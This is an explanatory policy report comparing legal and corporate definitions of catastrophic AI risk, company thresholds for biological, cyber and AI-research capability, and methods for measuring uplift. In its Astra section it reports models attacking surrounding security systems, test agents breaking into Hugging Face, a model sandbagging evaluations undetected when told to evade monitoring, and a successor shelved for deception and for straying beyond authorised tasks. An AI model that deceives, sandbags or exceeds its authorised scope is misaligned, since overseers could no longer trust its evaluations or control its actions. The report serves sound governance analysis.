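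3. It does the same to a well-defended industrial network.

The developer then writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It might accept the second tier only if outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. Signatories must consider the software that others may combine with the model and the computing power available when it runs, so a low score for the model alone isn't enough. If any systemic risk is unacceptable, the developer has committed not to release the model until it has reduced the risk.

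The Code doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers set that level themselves, but argues that having to do so in advance stops them from adjusting it when a release is near. This gives the Code an advantage over the second draft of NIST AI 800-1. The constraint is weaker between releases, because providers can then revise their risk tiers, though they have to justify the change.

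By August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's (2025) list. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Many of the smaller signatories do not make models with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter does not affect them.

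### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk in two parts. The first concerns the size of the harm. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

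- death or serious injury for more than 50 people; or
- property damage or losses above $1 billion.

The second part concerns what the model does in that incident. It must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
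- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk must satisfy both parts. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary combines them in one list, as if each item were enough. On that reading, a model that escaped its developer's control for an hour and did nothing would pose a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, it would pose one only if mass casualties or very large losses were foreseeable.

The second part excludes some very large harms. If a person directs a model throughout a cyberattack on a hospital network, the model has acted under human oversight, so the attack falls outside the definition however many patients die. The definition also excludes most accidents, even though legislators referred to "malfunctions" in the law's findings. If a model running a hospital pharmacy unsupervised miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients, the error would probably not count, because manslaughter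 is not on the list of crimes.

The legislature also excluded information that the public can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. This resembles the US institute's concept of marginal risk, but the California thresholds apply to the whole harm from an incident, and the model need only have contributed materially. If a model's expert help turns an attack that would have killed 40 people into one that kills 60, the attack passes the 50-person threshold although the model added only 20 deaths. If the model only repeated what was in a library book, the exclusion applies and none of the deaths count.

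New York began with a higher figure. The bill that legislators first passed used the term "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion in property damage. California had also considered a figure of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53. Hochul signed New York's final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

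The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), copies California's definition, including its figures and exclusions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two laws now use the same definition. Older summaries can be out of date. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's figure as 100 deaths, which was correct only for the earlier text. Under the amendment, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

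### Coverage compared

| | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Misuse risk | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | None | No figure; the impact must be significant | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction; little else if a person is in charge |
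| Accidents | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Loss of control | Only if someone misuses the model | Yes | Yes, if the harm is large enough |
| Slow social harm | Only through deliberate misuse | Yes; manipulation is mandatory, the rest depends on the developer's assessment | No; the harm must come from a single incident |
| Total or added harm | Added harm | Mixed; some risks refer to what the model makes easier, but there is no fixed baseline | Total harm, with an exclusion for public information |

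The single-incident rule excludes repeated smaller attacks as well as slow harm. Ten separate poisonings that killed 30 people each would kill 300 in all, but none would reach either state's death threshold. The same ten attacks would weigh heavily in an assessment under NIST AI 800-1, because the guidance includes the number of likely attempts in the probability of harm.

### An attack that kills 30 people and costs $800 million

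Suppose a small group uses a frontier model's expert help to make a chemical weapon and releases it in a railway station. Thirty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the attack costs $800 million. The help was not available from public sources, and all the definitions cover the model. The table gives the result for this attack and two variations, assuming for now that the developer could not have foreseen anything worse.

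| Definition | 30 dead, $800 million | The same, plus 25 people seriously injured | Cyberattack directed by a person, 300 dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1 | Yes, for the harm the model added | Yes, for the harm the model added | Yes, for the harm the model added |
| EU systemic risk | Yes, as a chemical risk | Yes, as a chemical risk | Yes, as a cyber risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE | No | Yes | No |

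Under NIST AI 800-1, the attack is clearly misuse, and the developer would have to work out how much the model contributed to it. If the group could have made the weapon almost as easily with other software, the marginal risk would be small despite the 30 deaths. Under EU law, one attack may not disrupt the whole European market, but anyone who can use the model or a product built on it has access to the same ability. The Code therefore treats help with chemical weapons as a systemic risk without requiring a particular number of victims.

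The attack falls short of both figures in the American state laws, and the laws don't allow the two kinds of harm to be added together. If 50 casualties and $1 billion are equally serious, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million. At that rate the 30 deaths are equivalent to $600 million, which with the $800 million in losses makes $1.4 billion. The attack still doesn't qualify, although one that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt nobody would. The $800 million may also be an overestimate for legal purposes, since medical bills and lost trade don't obviously count as property damage.

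In practice, whether an attack passes the threshold would probably depend on how many people it injured. Members of a religious group released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and sending about 5,000 to hospital. Few of those 5,000 had serious injuries, but the attack on the railway station, with 30 deaths, would need only 21 serious injuries to pass the threshold of 50. New York's old threshold of 100 would have required 70.

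The assumption about foresight matters even more. Catastrophic risk concerns what might happen, and the death toll of a chemical attack depends on the ventilation, the time of day and how quickly ambulances arrive. The model's help would be the same if the station were twice as crowded. A developer that could foresee 30 deaths could therefore usually foresee 60, and would have to treat the risk as catastrophic in advance, even if the eventual attack killed too few people to meet the legal threshold. The figures in the state laws exclude fewer risks before a release than they seem to, and matter more afterwards, when a developer has to decide whether it must report an actual event.

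Numerical and qualitative definitions differ because the first measure outcomes and the second measure abilities. California and New York refer to an outcome that officials can count once it has happened, but a developer testing a new model can measure only its abilities. The developer may find that the model answers difficult chemistry questions better than most graduate students, but it cannot test whether an attacker using the model would kill more than 50 people. The EU's tiers are based on abilities, so they don't require this prediction, but they let two companies set different thresholds.

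The state laws have the same drawback. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose the thresholds themselves, and neither state has specified which test result should decide the matter. Two companies could get the same result on the same chemistry test, and only one could treat its model as a potential cause of more than 50 casualties.

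## How companies define dangerous capability

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for when a model's ability to help with biological weapons counts as dangerous. Their thresholds differ in whom the model would have to help, what alternative its help is compared with, and how much harm would have to follow.

### The Seoul commitments

At the second AI safety summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. They included OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government, each company would publish a framework, if it had not already done so, setting out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If safeguards could not keep a risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

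The signatories agreed to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk rather than a common one, with advice from "trusted actors including home governments as appropriate", and to publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined before then.

At the end of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More than two years later, the companies still use their own thresholds.

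There was a case for letting companies set their own thresholds, since a common figure chosen in 2024 would probably have been wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company still can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. But under the Seoul arrangement, the company that sets a threshold also loses sales if its own model passes it.

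### From threshold to release decision

A company safety framework connects a threshold to a test, a set of safeguards and a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in most detail:

1. **Threshold.** OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and which abilities it would need. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing danger. At the Critical level, it creates a new kind of danger.
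2. **Test.** OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and decides beforehand which scores suggest that the model has reached a threshold. It uses a version that almost never refuses, to see what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. It can also order slower work, such as a laboratory study.
3. **Safeguards.** Staff list the ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards and report how well those work.
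4. **Decision.** The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether to release the model. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI bases the decision on "holistic judgment" as well as the scores, so even someone who had seen every score could not be sure what it would decide.

OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement qualify. Persuasion did not meet these criteria, so the company dropped it in April 2025. It moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting.

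Until February 2026, Anthropic tied each threshold to a fixed package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. In the current version of its policy, 3.4, it recommends that developers past a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

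Google DeepMind, whose *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1) dates from April 2026, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version explains how the company sets them. Staff identify the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. In an April 2026 update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025), the company added a further type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

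Outsiders usually learn of a breach only if the company reports it. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its version history. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it was judging its own conduct. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, has had to approve the outside experts who review the company's Risk Reports.

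### Thresholds for biological weapons

The table compares the main thresholds for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's entry uses the September 2025 wording, and its threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's entry comes from its August 2025 framework.

| Level | Whom the model helps | Compared with | Size of harm | Are safeguards counted? | Consequence of crossing |
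|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background, making known weapons | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Strong security, and safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts developing a highly dangerous new threat; or the model completes the work without people | No date given | Potentially millions of deaths | No | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
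| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | "Catastrophic", with no figure | No | Keep existing protections or improve them |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers |
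| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | The same actors without the model | "Severe", with no figure | No | Safeguards, and an internal review before release |
| xAI | Anyone who asks a restricted question | None | Not part of the test | Yes | No release until the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 |

The baseline date matters because AI tools keep improving. Suppose that 10% of novices can plan an attack with the tools of 2021, and that each of five successive models raises the figure by four percentage points. Each model appears to add little risk compared with the one before, but together the five triple the success rate. OpenAI's fixed baseline date keeps this cumulative increase from being missed. The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 recommends measuring the risk that a model adds, but a developer could follow that advice using last month's best model as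 the baseline and still miss the cumulative increase.

The companies also set a much higher threshold for harm than the state laws do. OpenAI's minimum of thousands of casualties is at least 40 times California's threshold of more than 50. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A chemical attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of both companies' definitions.

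Anthropic says in its policy that it handles the legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI does the same with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for the four dangers in the EU's Code of Practice. These include harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the list of dangers it chose itself. California requires large developers to comply with the safety framework they publish under SB 53, which gives companies a reason to keep their more ambitious promises in other documents.

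OpenAI promises that if a model could help create a novel biological weapon, the company will stop development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to pause, but it would apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to the most likely routes to such a weapon. It thinks the danger calls for more, and recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Security at that level should stop even well-funded attackers from stealing a model.

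Meta chose a threshold that depends on what competitors have released. Under its February 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the risk. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable an attack. OpenAI credits the framework as one source for the criteria it uses to choose which dangers to track.

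xAI's rule is the easiest to check, since anyone with its question set could repeat the test. But it measures only how often the safeguarded product answers. A model could pass while being an excellent weapons adviser to anyone who found a way around its refusals.

Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft first runs general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning and programming. It examines a model for dangerous abilities only if those results suggest it may have them. This saves expensive expert work on weak models, but could miss a model that is mediocre overall and unusually good at virology.

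### One test result under three frameworks

Suppose a developer recruits 300 science graduates with no training in weapons. It asks them to plan the production and release of a known pathogen that could kill about 5,000 people. Experts judge whether each plan would work. The graduates work in three groups of 100:

- With the search tools of 2021, 10 write a workable plan.
- With a rival's model, which anyone can download, 26 do.
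- With the new model, its refusals switched off, 30 do.

In a later trial with the new model's safeguards on, only 11 in 100 succeed. Assume that the differences are not due to chance. (The next section covers how testers establish that, and how they measure uplift, the improvement that a model brings.)

| Level | Does the result cross it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Almost certainly | OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release |
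| OpenAI, Critical | No | Nothing further |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The wording leaves it open | Existing protections continue either way |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | No | Nothing further |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | The wording leaves it open | Internal experts decide |

OpenAI compares the new model with the tools of 2021, so the relevant figures are 30 and 10. The framework has no number for "meaningful" help, but it would be hard to argue that tripling the success rate doesn't qualify. The rival's model doesn't affect this step. The evidence is weaker because the graduates only wrote plans, while OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group could ask for a laboratory study before deciding. The score of 11 with safeguards on would matter later, as evidence that the safeguards work.

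The graduates have the kind of background that Anthropic describes, and the model has helped them a good deal. It is unclear whether 5,000 deaths count as catastrophic if the word means something like the destabilisation of global systems, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and arguably had that effect. The answer changes little in practice for Anthropic, because it already applies the protections that this threshold requires.

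Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording requires estimating how much expected harm the model adds. Suppose that ten groups attempt such an attack in a decade, and that one workable plan in 20 leads to 5,000 deaths. Compared with 2021 tools, the model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and adds 10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 5,000, or 500, expected deaths. Compared with the rival's model, it raises the rate by four percentage points and adds 100. The wording does not specify which comparison to use or whether either total is "severe", so two careful analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

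The result crosses neither threshold for new weapons, because the pathogen is known and the graduates still did much of the work. Under a rule like xAI's, none of the three main results would matter, because the developer would count only how often the finished product answered restricted questions.

### Cyber attack and automated AI research

OpenAI has detailed thresholds for cyber attack. Anthropic's thresholds cover known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none is specifically for cyber attack. This gap is surprising given the American government's focus on hacking ability. Anthropic can still act without such a threshold, because it clarified in April 2026 that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if its policy did not require it.

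None of the thresholds in the next table takes safeguards into account. The Google DeepMind entries again use the September 2025 wording.

| Level | Whom the model helps, or replaces | Compared with | Harm in view | Consequence of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Attackers who want to automate operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Present limits on the scale of attacks | Far more attacks of existing kinds | Strong security, and safeguards before release and large-scale internal use |
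| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Anyone who can state a goal; the model does the rest | No date given | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Attackers planning high-impact operations | The same attackers without the model | "Severe", with no figure | Safeguards, and an internal review before release |
| OpenAI, High, AI research | OpenAI's own researchers, as a skilled engineering assistant would | The same researchers in 2024 | None directly; it is an early warning | Strong security |
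| OpenAI, Critical, AI research | Replaces researchers | The pace of progress in 2024 | New dangers appear faster than staff can control them | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replaces all its research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | Staff costs, or the pace without much help from AI | Threats to international security or the balance of power | Security projects, full logging of AI development, an externally reviewed report |
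| Google DeepMind, AI research | Researchers developing AI | Historical rates of progress | Severe harm from rapid, poorly controlled progress | Tighter security and other safeguards |

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to automation. OpenAI's Critical level requires producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Because progress compounds, these thresholds are further apart than they look. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of training by nine in a year. The yearly gain would be 9², or 81, at double that pace and 9⁵, or about 59,000, at five times the pace. A company whose progress had tripled would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it had also built what OpenAI calls a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which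 reaches the Critical level by itself.

Developers also revise these thresholds as their models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy with a different test for AI research, which it clarified in April. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons.

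Some of Anthropic's revisions are improvements. The original wording on doubled progress could have referred to the abilities of models or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic settled on the former. But the company has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so anyone checking whether it kept a promise must first establish which version was in force.

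Anthropic may since have reached one of its thresholds. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Swedish news item also reports that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, criticised a race towards AI that can build itself. This suggests that the threshold was the one for AI research, but the evidence is weak because the item is an AI-written summary of a newspaper report.

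### If competitors have weaker safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must also meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
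- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition may require very little if the competitor has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would then be more protective. The first condition is also weakest in that situation, because an attacker who can already download an unprotected model gains little from a second one. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 therefore gives less protection than it seems to. A competitor's release can't move a new model back below the High threshold, but it can reduce the safeguards OpenAI requires for models above it.

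Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it cannot "commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that some of those recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Anthropic has also adopted commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

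Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument has some force, but every developer can make it about its competitors. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its promises in anticipation. It is still firmer than OpenAI in one respect, because it promises to keep its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, while OpenAI's exception covers those weapons too.

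### Studies comparing the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has the widest coverage. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, read the policies of twelve companies and recorded which elements each one contained. All twelve named ways to hold the company accountable and to update the policy. Other elements were less common:

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
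|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| How often to test | 9 of 12 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |

Meta and Microsoft had all five elements, while xAI had only the two that every company had. The twelve companies METR covered do not include Samsung, Zhipu.ai or the Technology Innovation Institute, all of which signed the Seoul commitments. METR records whether a policy mentions an element, so a vague clause counts as much as a precise one. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level and Meta's promise to stop a model that "uniquely" enables an attack both count as conditions for halting, though Meta's could lapse once a competitor's model enabled the same attack.

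UK AISI's *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, collects advice from companies, governments and researchers on how to write a good framework. It covers risk assessment, risk reduction and company governance, but does not score companies. It is therefore more useful to a company drafting a policy than to a reader who wants to know which company's policy is best.

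*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%, so the low scores are not due just to a few weak frameworks. Almost no company stated in figures how much risk it would accept. A company could reasonably argue that the science doesn't yet support such figures, but industries such as nuclear power also had to set limits before they had good data.

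The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. A company's safety framework is only one part of its grade, so the grades are a poor guide to how well each company has defined its thresholds.

These comparisons all predate the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found Google DeepMind's version an overall improvement, mainly because of the Tracked Capability Levels and a higher security standard. It also called the new governance section thin and objected that the company still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

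### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI's first model at the Critical level shows how much room a framework's wording leaves for interpretation. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached that level for cyber attack. The company acted on this uncertain result, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes extra monitoring of Astra from that date. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It was still holding back its largest planned run.

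OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

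On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. A model can meet this definition by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The expert-led work that OpenAI described concerned one browser and one operating system. The company could have argued that this wasn't "many", but it took the more cautious reading.

Two days later OpenAI released the model. Its framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but by the time OpenAI made the formal finding, it had already decided that its safeguards were sufficient. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It promised a revision on 18 August but judged Astra by the 2025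 definitions.

OpenAI had evidence for its confidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring.

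On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

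OpenAI released a model at its highest level of danger and shelved the successor because of how it behaved. The two decisions are consistent under the framework, because capability thresholds determine how strong the safeguards must be, and good behaviour can be one of those safeguards. A developer may argue, for example, that a model shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception. But the framework contains no figure for how much deception is too much, and no government had to approve either decision.

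On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would move the main check from a model's release to its training, where the Hugging Face break-in had shown that harm could already occur. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month. Nobody could work out from the Preparedness Framework how far GPT-6.1 had fallen short, or how much better its successor had to be.

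## Uplift, the quantity behind many thresholds

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated alternative, such as internet search. Testers usually measure it by giving one group the model and another the alternative, then comparing the groups' success rates. In a randomised controlled trial, they assign people to groups at random, so any difference in talent or motivation between the groups is due to chance. The result depends as much on the alternative as on the model.

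### The arithmetic

Uplift has two common forms. If a share p of people succeed with the model and a share q succeed with the alternative, then

difference = p − q

ratio = p ÷ q

Suppose 10% of science graduates can complete a task with internet search, and 25% can with a new model. The new model's uplift over internet search is 15 percentage points, or 2.5 times. If 20% can complete the task with an older model, the new model's uplift over the older one is 5 points, or 1.25 times. A company could correctly report either result.

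The difference gives the number of extra successes. If 1,000 people attempt the task, a 15-point uplift means 150 more succeed. The ratio can make a rare event look alarming, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is a fourfold increase but adds only three successes per 1,000 attempts. But the ratio may carry over better to the real world. If real attackers succeed a tenth as often as volunteers in a laboratory, the ratio could still be 2.5 while the difference shrinks from 15 points to 1.5. Readers can calculate both the difference and the ratio if a report gives both success rates.

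Some researchers report an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. A 25% success rate means one success for every three failures, and a 10% rate means one for every nine, so the odds ratio is 3. When a model helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the simple ratio, so a reader who mistakes it for the simple ratio will overestimate the uplift.

| Alternative | Succeed with it | Succeed with the new model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | People needed in each group |
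|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 | About 100 |
| Older model | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 | 1.33 | About 1,100 |

The last column gives the group size needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the new model with the older one takes about 11 times as many people. A small trial of that kind will usually detect nothing, even if the new model helps.

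In the previous section's imaginary trial, with 100 graduates in each group, the new model beat the search tools of 2021 by 20 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 9 to 31 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new model beat the rival's model by only 4 points, with an interval from −8 to 16, so a real trial with these results would not show whether the new model was any better.

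Testers can also measure uplift as time saved. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the study measured the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the total uplift from AI.

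### Definitions and guidance

Organisations also disagree about what "uplift" covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) compares several uses. RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while UK AISI uses the term for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. Anthropic used it much as UK AISI does but did not define the method. OpenAI seldom used the word, and in 2024 used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which a tester can measure without human participants. NIST (2026) has also used it for a benefit, "workforce or productivity uplift".

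Some studies find negative uplift, although the word implies an improvement. METR's first trial with experienced programmers, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed them down by about 20%.

The US institute released draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes it as an initial public draft open for comment until 22 February 2027, so its recommendations may change. NIST covers tests without human participants in a separate draft, NIST AI 800-2, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

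RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) had covered both kinds of test in one document 18 months earlier. It has suggestions for human uplift studies, for benchmarks and for many kinds of test at once, organized into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. They are meant to make results sound, reproducible and applicable beyond the test. NIST's use of separate documents can be justified because testers can rerun a benchmark on the same model many times, but can't reuse a person as a novice on a task that person has already done.

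Kelly and colleagues set out 33 guidelines, written as requirements rather than suggestions. They want a significance level of 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%, for new claims that AI caused an effect. The stricter level protects against false alarms, but it suits scientific discovery better than safety decisions. With the 10% and 25% success rates above, a trial would need about 170 people in each group instead of 100, and a smaller trial would be more likely to miss a real danger. Their advice to report the size of the effect with its interval is more useful to a regulator than either cutoff.

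### Choosing the participants, the comparison and the task

Guidance can direct testers to justify their choices, but some choices have no good option. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

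**Participants.** Testers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and may give up sooner. Results also depend on how skilled participants are with AI. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, and more if the same people came back after six months of practice. A trial of beginners can therefore be accurate when it is run but underestimate how much the same model will help people a year later.

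Some studies limit the comparison group to internet search, while others give it access to human experts or alternative software. Search engines now include AI answers, so testers must block these or accept that the comparison group is using AI too. Members of that group may also use AI against the rules, which is harder to prevent than cheating in a drug trial because AI is easy to get online.

Recruiting a comparison group that works without AI is also becoming hard. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more programmers were refusing to join METR's second trial because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helps those programmers most, the trial will underestimate uplift. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Giving everyone a model, as METR did in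 a later pilot, avoids the refusals but removes the comparison with unaided work.

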